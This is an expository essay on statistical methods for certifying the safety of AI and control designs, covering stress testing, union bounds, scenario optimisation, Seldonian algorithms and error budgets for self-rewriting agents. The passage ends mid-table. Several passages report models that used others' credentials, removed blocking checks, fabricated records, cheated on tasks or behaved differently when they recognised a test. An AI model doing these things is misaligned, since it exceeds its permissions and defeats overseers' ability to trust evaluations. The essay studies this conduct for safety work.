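Testers who want to find rare failures can search for them instead of waiting for random tests to hit one. Engineers call one such method *adaptive stress testing*. In 2015 Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues used it on a system that warns pilots of an imminent collision. The method works in a simulator in which chance events, such as the other pilot's manoeuvres, have known probabilities:

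1. Choose the chance events in a simulated flight instead of drawing them at random.
2. Score the flight. The score is higher if the aircraft come closer together, highest if they nearly collide, and lower if the chosen events are improbable.
3. Use the scores to choose events for the next flight, and repeat.

The search therefore looks for the most likely way in which the system can fail.

Suppose a flight has 20 steps, with a 10% chance of a gust at each, and the aircraft nearly collide only if there is a gust at five particular steps. One random flight in 100,000 ends this way, so a tester needs about 300,000 random flights for a 95% chance of seeing it. If each of the five gusts brings the aircraft closer together, a directed search can start with a flight without gusts, try adding one at each step in turn, and keep those that reduce the distance. It finds the near-collision within 21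 flights. Because the tester knows the chance of each gust, they can also calculate that the system's failure probability is at least 1 in 100,000.

This works because the search can measure its progress before it reaches the failure. If the distance changed only when all five gusts were present, adding them one at a time would not guide the search. The signature backdoor is an extreme case of this problem, because a signature with one wrong digit has no more effect than a random string.

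*Automated red-teaming* applies the same idea to AI models, using other AI models to invent the situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes it as one of three approaches, alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI's auditing agents found models that used other people's credentials to complete a task, removed checks that blocked them, or made up records without telling the user.

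Discovering a failure proves that it can happen, but does not show how often it will. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* summarises OpenAI's caution that audit results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not measure how often a problem occurs in real use. Adaptive stress testing can at least put a lower bound on the frequency, because its simulator assigns a probability to every event. Nobody has such probabilities for everything users may ask an AI agent to do.

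The rate of severe harm that Anthropic found depends heavily on where the scenarios come from. The four incidents involved seven runs. When Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, it found these incidents again and no others as severe, a rate of about one run in 69 million. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. These included six of the seven runs, or about one in 23,500. In the exercise that Anthropic built to provoke such behaviour, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs. These rates, none of which measures ordinary use, also cover different models and somewhat different kinds of harm, but most of the difference between them comes from the choice of scenarios.

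When no failure turns up, random tests are better evidence than an automated red team's failed attempts, because the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The red team's attempts give no such bound, however many there are, because they are not independent draws from any distribution that the developer cares about. A directed search of this kind can miss unsafe scenarios, so finding none is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search would probably have found one if it existed.

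Anthropic's first scan is an example of this. There were too many transcripts to read, so an AI agent searched for the relevant ones. It missed a set in which the model had also had internet access, and that set contained the fourth incident.

Developers can estimate the chance that a search will detect a fault by running the same search on models with known faults. Suppose a red team examines ten models, each with a planted fault, and finds every fault. If these faults are a random sample of their kind, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the team misses at most 26% of faults of that kind. A developer who initially gave the real model a 50% chance of having such a fault could lower that to about 21% (0.26/1.26) after a search that found nothing.

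Anthropic's simulated attack on Hugging Face included a check of this kind. None of the eight production models attacked the site, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The simulation can bring out this behaviour in at least one model inclined to it, which makes the eight results of 0% more informative. It might still miss a model with a different fault, and people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

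### Designs that recognise a test

The third problem arises when a design can tell tests from real use. Suppose it recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves safely in those. Only the remaining tests are informative, so the rule of three becomes

3/(n(1 − a)).

If the design recognises every test, even an unlimited number of clean results gives no bound.

Current models recognise many tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how often each of six models at OpenAI respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae reports that the models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. With a = 83.7%, the bound after 10,000 clean tests would rise from 0.03% to 0.18%.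 It would be higher still if the models sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas the formula assumes that models behave better when they recognise a test. Their behaviour seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of cases when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, which would be a reason to ignore a warning.

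Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them that this was a test made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. The comparison with real use is less certain than the results of this experiment, because the test cases only approximately match real ones.

In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) describes giving two of Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. In one of two conditions, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53% instead of 57%. A developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would underestimate its cheating on this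 task by a factor of about five. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a more systematic comparison of ten mostly older models. Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues gave the models everyday dilemmas, with rules that asked them to set aside values such as sympathy. They told the models either that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. The gap between the two conditions in how often a model followed the rules ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, averaged over 32 values.

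Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer than it is, so a developer cannot correct a safety score by assuming it is too high. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that benchmark scores can become "optimistic upper bounds" on safety. That may be true of Fable 5.2 in peralice's task, but OpenAI's test made its models look less safe than they were in similar real cases. In Anthropic's simulated incidents, too, believing that a situation was fake appeared to make models more likely to take harmful actions.

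Many published figures show how often models recognise that they are being tested, but not how this affects their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity during audits, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse this made the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can tell that many audit results depend on the model recognising the test, but they cannot adjust the results to account for it.

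Researchers can measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and repeating the audit. A comment in the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an earlier Anthropic system card that reports this experiment. Suppressing one such representation moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing others had much smaller effects. This is direct evidence that recognising the tests had made the model look safer in those audits.

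The method works only if the researchers suppress the right kind of test recognition. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that a model can think of a test in several ways that affect its behaviour differently, so lowering the overall rate at which it recognises tests is not a reliable goal. OpenAI's results support this, since a model that believed it was being tested on warnings behaved very differently from one that believed it was being tested on malicious instructions.

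## Guarantees that hold for whichever design the search picks

Two statistical remedies protect against designs that pass their tests by luck. A developer can test every candidate long enough that probably no unsafe one passes, and then pick any candidate that passes. Or the developer can let the search pick a design in any way, and then test only that design on new scenarios. Neither remedy covers situations outside the distribution of scenarios used for testing.

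### Covering every candidate at once

The first remedy uses the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their individual chances. Suppose a search compares M designs, and call a design unsafe if its failure probability is at least η. An unsafe design passes n independent tests with probability at most (1 − η)^n, so the chance that any unsafe design passes is at most

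M × (1 − η)^n.

In the running example, M is one million and η is 1%. With 300 tests of each configuration, the formula gives about 49,000, which is useless as a limit on a probability. With 1,673 tests of each, it gives 5%, so there is at least a 95% chance that no unsafe configuration passes. The developer can then pick any configuration that passed, for any reason. For a single configuration chosen in advance, 299 tests would give the same confidence.

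This result does not depend on how many configurations are safe. In the earlier calculation, 95% of the configurations that passed 981 tests each were safe, but only because one in 1,000 of all the configurations was safe. If none were safe, about 52 would still pass 981 tests. With 1,673 tests each, there would be at least a 95% chance that none passed.

A *false acceptance* is the approval of a design that does not meet the stated requirement. To keep its probability below δ, the developer needs

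n ≥ ln(M/δ) / ln(1/(1 − η)).

The number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of M, because every extra test multiplies the bound by 0.99. About 229 extra tests reduce the bound by a factor of ten, so the search can include ten times as many designs with the same guarantee. The table shows how many clean tests each design needs for η = 1% and δ = 5%.

| Designs covered | Clean tests per design |
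|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 1,000 | 986 |
| 1 million | 1,673 |
| 7 × 10^20 (20 settings with 11 values each) | 5,070 |
| 2^8,000 (every program of 1,000 characters) | 552,000 |
| 2^16,000,000,000 (every network with a billion 16-bit weights) | 1.1 trillion |

The bound also covers designs that the search never scores. Nobody could test all 7 × 10^20 combinations in the fourth row, but a developer who finds one that passes 5,070 tests can rely on the bound, no matter how the search found that design.

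The extra tests can add surprisingly little work. The developer can test every configuration on the same 1,673 scenarios, because the union bound does not require the results of different configurations to be independent. The developer can also stop testing a configuration at its first failure, which comes after 100 tests on average if the configuration is unsafe. Testing the million configurations then takes about 102 million runs, compared with 95 million if the limit is 300 tests each.

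Alamo and colleagues extend the bound to designs that fail a few of their tests. This helps if no design is perfect, or if the judge sometimes mistakes safe behaviour for unsafe. With up to m failures allowed and L = ln(M/δ), it is enough to run

n ≥ (L + m + √(2mL)) / η

tests. For a million designs and up to five failures, this comes to about 3,480 tests each.

The hard part is knowing what to count as M. If the search draws its designs at random without looking at any results, M is the number of draws. An evolutionary search uses its results to decide what to try next, so different test scenarios would have led it to different designs, and M must include every design it could have reached. For a search that tries 1,000 programs of 1,000 characters each, the relevant row of the table may be the fifth instead of the second.

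### Spaces with no limit on the number of designs

If M is infinite, the union bound doesn't give a sufficient number of tests. If the space contains programs of any length, then for any set of test scenarios it contains a program that stores those scenarios, behaves safely in them and fails in all others. If the search can use the test results to find such a program, no number of tests is enough.

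A guarantee can still cover every design in an infinite space if the designs are limited in how freely they can fit the tests. For these cases, Alamo and colleagues point to statistical learning theory. Its main measure is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, the size of the largest set of scenarios for which the space contains a design for each possible pattern of passes and failures. If this number is finite, a finite number of tests can be enough for such a guarantee.

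For example, in the drifting machine described earlier, a controller with setting k meets the Lyapunov condition at a nonzero drift x exactly when x² < k. There are infinitely many values of k, but no controller meets the condition at a drift of 1.5 and violates it at a drift of 1. The space therefore cannot produce every pattern on two drifts of different sizes, and its dimension is 1. The space of all programs has no such restriction, and its dimension is infinite.

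### The scenario approach

In the mid-2000s, Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi found a way to cover infinitely many designs in one important class of problems. Their *scenario approach* draws N scenarios at random and finds the cheapest design that meets the specification in all of them. In the form that Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, give in their review, the design's failure probability is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

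N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d),

where d is the number of variables that describe a design. For ε = 1%, β = one in a million and d = 10, this is 200 × (13.8 + 10), or about 4,760 scenarios. The formula is a convenient simplification, and the exact condition behind it requires only about 3,260.

High confidence requires relatively few extra scenarios because the number needed depends on β only through a logarithm. Lowering β from 5% to one in a million raises the requirement in this example from about 2,600 scenarios to 4,760. In contrast, making the failure probability ε ten times smaller requires ten times as many scenarios.

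The drift example shows why the approach works. Suppose each scenario is a random drift x, and we choose the smallest k for which x² ≤ k in all N scenarios. This k is the largest x² in the sample. A new drift breaks the limit only if it is larger in magnitude than all the earlier ones. Each of the N + 1 drifts is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the new one breaks the limit is 1/(N + 1).

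The same argument works with more variables. A *support scenario* is one whose removal would change the chosen design. Put N + 1 scenarios in random order and choose the cheapest design for the first N. If the last scenario is not a support scenario of the full set, leaving it out makes no difference, so the design is safe in it as well. With at most d support scenarios, the chance of a failure in the last one is therefore at most

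d/(N + 1).

For ten variables and 4,764 scenarios, this average is 0.21%. The 1% bound is higher because it must hold for all but one in a million samples.

### Where the argument needs convexity

The limit of d support scenarios comes from Helly's theorem, a result about convex sets. A set of designs is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members, such as their average. The scenario approach requires the designs that are safe in a given scenario to form a convex set.

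Without this condition, even a design with one variable can have many support scenarios. Suppose that lower values of the variable are better and that each scenario rules out a short range of values. If ten scenarios rule out the ranges from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on up to 10, the best permitted value is 10. Removing any one of them would permit a lower value, so all ten are support scenarios.

AI designs rarely meet the condition. Averaging the weights of two safe networks can produce an unsafe one, and two programs have no meaningful average. Even if the condition held, a network with a billion weights would need about 200 billion scenarios for ε = 1%. Alamo and colleagues also note that the guarantee applies only to the optimal design for the sample, whereas the union bound covers every design that passes. A stochastic search usually provides no proof that its result is optimal.

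The approach is more useful for controllers with a few variables. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) applies it to a controller that plans from recorded data instead of a model of the system. The scenarios are built from the controller's past prediction errors. In simulations of a Boeing 747 and a pair of water tanks, this controller broke its limits significantly less often than the standard version. But the theorem covers random draws from the stored errors, so the guarantee holds in later use only if future errors follow the same distribution.

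Guaranteeing a very low failure probability takes many scenarios, even for simple designs. In *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling*, Choi, Deo and colleagues (2024) calculate that a design with one variable needs 7,992 scenarios to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a failure probability of at most 0.1%. They propose using fewer scenarios but requiring a safety margin in each. If the uncertain quantities follow a normal distribution, tightening the constraints by a factor of 1.2 reduces the number to 969. This reduction depends on an assumption about how quickly events become rarer as they become more extreme, which the original method does not need. Their theorem also describes only what happens as the permitted failure probability approaches zero.

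### Counting the scenarios that mattered

Later versions of the theory drop the convexity requirement and wait until the search has finished to count the scenarios that determined the design. A *support list* is a selection of the scenarios that would have led the search to the same design on its own. If k scenarios are enough to do this, the other N − k act like fresh tests, because the design does not depend on them.

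The developer does not know in advance which k scenarios will matter, but the union bound can cover every possibility. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k scenarios out of N, and each leads to one design. The chance that any of these designs has a failure probability above ε and still passes the remaining tests is at most

C(N, k) × (1 − ε)^(N − k).

Since k is also unknown in advance, the developer divides β equally among the N possible values from 0 to N − 1. With 4,764 scenarios and a β of one in a million, the bound on the failure probability is 1.9% if ten scenarios determine the design and about 10% if a hundred do. There is no guarantee if the design depends on every scenario.

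This version could in principle cover a search over AI designs, but counting the scenarios in a support list is difficult. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that finding such a list may mean removing scenarios one at a time and solving the problem again after each removal. An evolutionary search could need thousands of complete reruns with the same random numbers. A search that uses the details of every failure may also depend on most of its scenarios, which would make the bound useless.

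People use the method on smaller problems. *RKHS method for computing Koopman-based Lyapunov functions* (2026) applies the non-convex theory to check a candidate Lyapunov function, which would otherwise need a proof from a complete verifier. The software package in *Scen-Opt* (2026) automates the counting of support scenarios for convex problems. Counting can help with these problems too, since one with many variables may have only a few support scenarios.

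### Adding a separate check

Another way to reduce the number of scenarios is to accept that the optimisation will sometimes fail, and check its result. Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, proposes the following loop:

1. Draw a modest number of scenarios and find the best design for them.
2. Test this design on separate scenarios.
3. If it fails too often, return to step 1 with new scenarios. Otherwise, return the design.

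Suppose step 1 has a 60% chance of producing a good enough design. With a perfect check, the loop takes 1.67 rounds on average, and the chance that it takes more than 23 is below one in a billion. For the earlier problem with ten variables and ε = 1%, a 60% chance of success requires about 1,050 scenarios per round, compared with 3,260 for near certainty in a single round.

Most systems have no perfect check, so Calafiore also analyses a check that counts failures in a random sample. This check can approve a bad design by chance, and repeating it gives bad designs more opportunities to pass.

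Calafiore assumes convexity for the optimisation, but the check does not need it. Geng and Xie point out that a bound based on separate samples can evaluate designs from any method, whereas the scenario bounds apply only to designs produced by the scenario approach. A test on fresh scenarios therefore suits a search over AI designs much better. Its bound holds regardless of how many designs the search tried, how large the design space is or how the search found the chosen design, as long as the test scenarios did not influence the choice.

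### Seldonian algorithms

A *Seldonian algorithm* makes a fresh test part of the search and returns a design only if it passes. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named the idea after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is above zero when a design is unacceptable, and a permitted error rate δ. The algorithm a, which turns data D into a design a(D), must satisfy

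Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The requirement applies to the algorithm as a whole. Over many possible data sets, it may return an unacceptable design in at most a share δ of cases. An algorithm usually meets this requirement in three steps:

1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate by any method.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on g for the candidate, with confidence 1 − δ. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise return "no solution found".

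The third step needs a formula that turns a sample average into a reliable bound. For n independent harm scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper bound

sample average + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Suppose the average harm may be at most 5%, and the candidate averages 2% on 1,000 test cases. With δ = 5%, the bound is 2% + 3.9% = 5.9%, so the algorithm returns "no solution found". With 2,000 cases and the same average, the bound is 4.7% and the candidate passes. The first rejection may have been unnecessary, because if every case is either harmful or harmless, an exact calculation for 20 harmful cases in 1,000 gives a bound of about 2.9%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound because it also has to cover graded scores.

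Thomas and colleagues also used Student's t-test, which estimates the uncertainty from the variation in the sample. It often gives a tighter bound but can be badly wrong for rare failures. If none of 100 cases shows harm, the sample has no variation, so the t-test gives an upper bound of zero, while the rule of three gives 3%.

This framework grew out of 2015 work on *high-confidence policy improvement*, which replaces an existing policy only if the data show with high confidence that the new one is better. The data often come from the old policy, since trying the new one could be dangerous. The algorithm therefore uses importance sampling, which weights each recorded sequence of decisions by how much more or less likely the new policy would make it. These weights can vary enormously when sequences are long. If the new policy makes each of 20 recorded decisions 1.5 times as likely, that sequence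 gets a weight of more than 3,000.

### The early experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on two problems. In the first, algorithms predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from their scores on nine entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between men's and women's average errors within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability.

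Thomas and colleagues use an artificial example about job applicants to show that more data would not have solved this problem. Even the most accurate possible straight-line prediction overrated one group relative to the other by 0.67 points, on a scale where most values lie between −3 and 3. The unfairness came from using accuracy as the objective.

The second problem was to adjust insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The Seldonian algorithm could change the treatment only if there was statistical confidence that the change would not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard learning algorithm often proposed treatments that made it more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a treatment in 200 trials, and it was able to improve the treatment with three to six months of data.

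By the rule of three, 200 trials without an error put the error rate on this simulator below about 1.5%. The experiment does not show how the method performs when the simulator is wrong. Thomas and colleagues say that the framework cannot prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never thought of.

### Recent uses

A 2025 method applies the same three steps to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses one part of the data to train a candidate model and the rest to calculate an upper bound on its unsafe behaviour. If the bound is too high, perhaps because there is too little data, the method returns no model. As with any fresh test, the guarantee does not cover errors in the measure of unsafe behaviour.

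*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) objects that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but cannot regulate a policy that someone else has already trained. This is true of the complete algorithm, which controls how the candidate is produced. The safety test alone works on any policy whose developer never saw the test data, but it can only approve or reject the policy, not make it safer.

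*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) is the closest recent example to a random search over AI designs. Its method evolves neural networks that control simulated robots. It adds random noise to a network's weights, estimates which direction improves the results, and moves the weights that way. A separate check then runs the network in new random scenarios. If the network violates the specification in any of them, the method adds some of the failures to its training scenarios and continues the search. If the computing budget runs out before a network passes this check, the method reports that it found no solution.

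A network passes only if, with 99% confidence, it breaks the specification in at most 1% of scenarios. Curcio and colleagues ran the safety part of this check on 25 policies from a public collection, trained by other people with standard methods. Only six passed, and all four policies for a walking humanoid failed.

The evolved networks passed while remaining competitive. For the humanoid, the method certified a minimum reward of 12,240, while the best average that Curcio and colleagues cite for a standard method is 11,888. For a four-legged robot, the certified minimum was 6,505 and the best average for a standard method was 10,133. The humanoid run took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, equivalent to about 10,900 hours on one. The standard methods took between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

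Curcio and colleagues' certificate allows the humanoid to fall in up to 1% of scenarios and applies only to the simulator, so it does not support their statement that the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state". The method also checks each new candidate at the same 99% confidence, so the chance of approving a bad one at some point can exceed 1%.

### What one fresh test is worth

A design that passes a fresh test with a 5% error rate is not necessarily 95% likely to be safe. In the running example, about 50,000 configurations passed the first 300 tests, and only 2% of those are safe. If 10,000 developers each pick one of these at random, about 200 will pick a safe configuration and about 9,800 an unsafe one. Each developer then runs fresh tests on their choice and approves it if it never fails.

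| Fresh tests | Safe configurations approved | Unsafe configurations approved | Chance that an approved one is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 200 | 485 | 29% |
| 681 | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.4 | 99.8% |

With 299 tests, the fresh test meets its guarantee. It approves 485 of the 9,800 unsafe configurations (5%), and fewer than 5% of all developers make a false acceptance. But 71% of the 685 developers who approve their configuration have approved an unsafe one, because far more developers started with an unsafe configuration than with a safe one.

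A developer can guarantee the 5% error rate without knowing anything about the search, but the chance that a configuration is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test. When that earlier likelihood is uncertain, it is usually best to run more tests. In this example, every 229 clean tests multiply the odds that a configuration is safe by ten. Even if only one configuration in a million were safe, about 1,670 clean tests, including those in the search, would raise the chance to 95%. The union bound requires almost the same number for a million designs.

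The union bound is the better choice in the running example. With about 7% more runs than the original search, it would leave the developer with all 1,000 safe configurations and probably no unsafe ones. If the developer instead picks one survivor of the 300 tests and runs 1,000 fresh tests on it, there is a 98% chance that it fails. But a fresh test still works when nobody knows how many designs the search might have produced, as with agents that rewrite their own code. If the candidate fails, the developer will want to test another, and each further attempt gives an unsafe design a new chance to pass.

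## Repeated approval in systems that modify themselves

A self-modifying system proposes a change to itself and adopts it if it passes a test. The new version then proposes the next change, and the process repeats. A 5% chance of accepting a bad change may be tolerable for a single decision, but a system that makes hundreds of decisions with that error rate will almost certainly adopt some bad changes.

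### Proof before every rewrite

The Gödel machine avoids this problem by accepting only proofs. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives it axioms, formal statements assumed to be true, that describe how the hardware carries out each instruction, what earns reward, how the environment may respond, and the machine's initial software. Part of that software searches for a rewrite and a proof that making it now leads to a higher expected reward than leaving the software unchanged.

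If the machine keeps its current software, it continues to search for something better, so the proof must show that making the rewrite now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available one, relative to the axioms and the initial proof search method. If the axioms are true, the machine never makes a false acceptance, however often it rewrites itself.

Schmidhuber notes that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. For learned systems, this rules out nearly every useful change. Suppose a coding agent considers changing itself to reread each file before editing it. The benefit depends on how a language model with billions of weights responds to the extra text, and on the tasks that users will bring. Nobody has axioms that describe either well enough for a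 proof.

Schmidhuber argues that humans could not do much without a proof either, but people can try a change and see whether it helps, and later self-modifying agents do the same. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews systems that rewrite their own *harness*, the prompts, tools and program code around a fixed language model. The simplest keep only the current version and adopt a change if it passes their checks. Others, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, keep an archive of versions and can build on any of them. Both kinds rely on scores from a limited number of runs, so a change can score well by luck without being an improvement.

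### How false acceptances add up

Suppose a system tests 40 useless changes, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that the system rejects all 40 is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so it has an 87% chance of adopting at least one. On average it adopts two. After 100 such tests, the chance of adopting at least one is over 99%.

If the developer knows that there will be 40 tests, running each at a level of 5%/40, or 0.125%, keeps the total chance of a false acceptance to at most 5%, by the union bound. A system with no planned end needs a different method, because at any fixed level, however strict, a false acceptance becomes almost certain if useless proposals keep coming.

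Some systems use no error level. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model groups its own failed runs by cause and proposes small changes to its harness. The method then runs each changed harness on two sets of tasks, one that supplied the failures and another that is not shown to the model. It accepts a change if neither set has fewer passes than before and at least one has more.

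If results vary randomly between runs, a change with no effect has roughly an even chance of avoiding a decline on each of the two sets. It therefore passes about a quarter of the time, or slightly more because a tie on one set is allowed. Running each candidate twice, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes the scores more precise but barely changes this pass rate. When several changes pass in the same round, the method merges them without testing the combination.

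The final harness passed more tasks in both sets for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. Overall gains ranged from 3.5 to 40.6 percentage points. The largest, from 44.4% to 85.0% on 180 tasks, is far too big to be luck. The smaller gains are less certain because the method used the unseen tasks to choose its changes, so scores on those tasks are subject to the optimizer's curse.

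Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, tried Self-Harness with a different model and three existing harnesses, and scored the results on tasks not used in the search. Across 12 combinations of harness and benchmark, the final harness did better than the original in three, the same in four and worse in five. In the worst case, the success rate fell from about 21% to 10%. Xu and colleagues suggest that chance gains and undetected losses accumulate from round to round.

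Xu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and some of the differences amount to a single task. Zhang and colleagues had also started from a deliberately minimal harness, which left more room for real improvement. Still, the results fit the earlier finding that reported gains are least reliable when the starting point is already good. Xu and colleagues' own method confirms each change on a second batch of mostly unused tasks, and it never ended below its starting point in the 12 combinations.

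Stricter checks do not always raise the final score. Shah and Kathrotia compared a free rewrite of a whole harness with a version that changed one part at a time and had to pass validation. On 40 new programming tasks, the original harness solved 2, the free rewrite 17, and the checked version 16. The checked version used about a tenth as much text per task as the free rewrite, but its developers had also limited how much it could use.

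### One error budget for every change

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test. Their method, published in October 2025 and revised in 2026, sets a limit δ on the chance that the system ever adopts a change that is no improvement. Each attempt to approve a change works as follows:

1. Propose changes, and screen them on development data in any way.
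2. Choose one candidate and freeze it, together with the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. Reserve an error allowance α_k for the attempt before seeing any results. The number k counts all attempts so far, including those that failed or broke off.
4. Run both versions on the same fresh scenarios and record the difference between their scores in each one.
5. Adopt the candidate if it passes the test at level α_k, and otherwise keep the current version. The allowance is spent either way.

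One suitable schedule is

α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)].

For δ = 5%, the allowance δ/[k(k + 1)] is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.012% for the twentieth. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first K allowances add up to δ × (1 − 1/(K + 1)), which stays below δ however long the system runs.

Let μ_k be the candidate's true average score minus that of the current version. The theorem assumes that whenever μ_k ≤ 0, the candidate passes with probability at most α_k, given everything that happened before the test. It then follows that

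P(the system ever adopts a change with μ_k ≤ 0) ≤ δ.

The proof adds up the allowances using the union bound. Later candidates may depend on earlier results in any way, provided that each attempt uses fresh evidence. If the scoring rule and the scenario distribution also stay the same, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that every adopted change is a real improvement and the system's true average score therefore never falls.

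As with any fresh test, only the designs that the system submits for approval use up allowances. If it considers a billion programs but submits 20, it uses 20 allowances.

### The number of tests per change

Rejecting every change would also satisfy the theorem, so a useful system needs enough evidence to recognise real improvements. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the test uses Hoeffding's inequality. A candidate with a true gain of μ passes with probability at least 1 − β if the number of scenario pairs is

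n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))².

With a true gain of 0.02, δ = 0.05 and a 90% chance of passing (β = 0.1), the first attempt has α₁ = 0.025 and needs 5,000 × (1.921 + 1.517)², or about 59,000 pairs. The twentieth attempt needs about 102,000 and the thousandth about 158,000. The requirement grows slowly with the number of attempts, as it did with the union bound, but halving the true gain quadruples the number of pairs needed.

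These figures cover the worst case, and other tests often need far less data. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and that the candidate alone is right in 6% of scenarios and the current version alone in 4%. An exact test that compares these two counts needs about 2,600 pairs for the first attempt and 6,100 for the twentieth.

How long the comparison takes also depends on what the system adopts. Each pair is two answers to one scenario when comparing trained models, but two new training runs when comparing training methods, because one good run does not show that a method usually works. If each run takes 30 minutes, as in the search for methods against alignment failures, 59,000 pairs would take almost seven years on one machine.

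### Tests that can stop at any time

An ordinary test's guarantee no longer holds if the developer keeps collecting evidence until the candidate passes. Developers may be tempted to do this because they rarely know the true gain in advance. If they check the result after every new pair and set no limit on the number of pairs, even a useless change will eventually pass.

Wu and colleagues solve this with a test based on betting. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a fraction λ of it on the candidate in each fresh scenario. If X is the candidate's score minus the current version's, the bet multiplies the money by 1 + λX. After n scenarios, the amount is

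(1 + λX₁) × (1 + λX₂) × … × (1 + λXₙ).

If the candidate is no better than the current version, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the money does not grow on average. Jean Ville proved that the chance of it ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. The developer can check the money as often as they like and accept the candidate as soon as it reaches 1/α.

For the first attempt, the money must reach 1/α₁ = 40. With λ = 0.5, a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so ten straight wins are enough, but one win and one loss together cost a quarter of the money. With λ = 0.1, a win and a loss together cost only 1%, but reaching 40 takes 39 straight wins.

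If the fraction bet is too large, the test can miss a real improvement. With λ = 0.2, a candidate that wins 55 bets and loses 45 ends with slightly less money than it started with. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the starting money among several fractions and add up the results. PACE, the betting rule mentioned earlier, tests a single change in a similar way, and the error budget extends the protection to the whole series of changes.

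### Experiments with the error budget

In the main experiment, the "system" was a program that estimates areas under curves by dividing them into intervals. The proposed changes raised or lowered the number of intervals, and the score was the share of 36 problems that the program solved to a given accuracy. Wu and colleagues had computed every result in advance, so they knew which changes were real improvements.

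Each approval rule was run 2,000 times, for 40 rounds each time. Screening used eight pairs of results, and changes that looked better could go on to a betting test with up to 1,024 pairs. The table shows the results for the looser of two accuracy requirements.

| Approval rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Problems solved at the end | Pairs used per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
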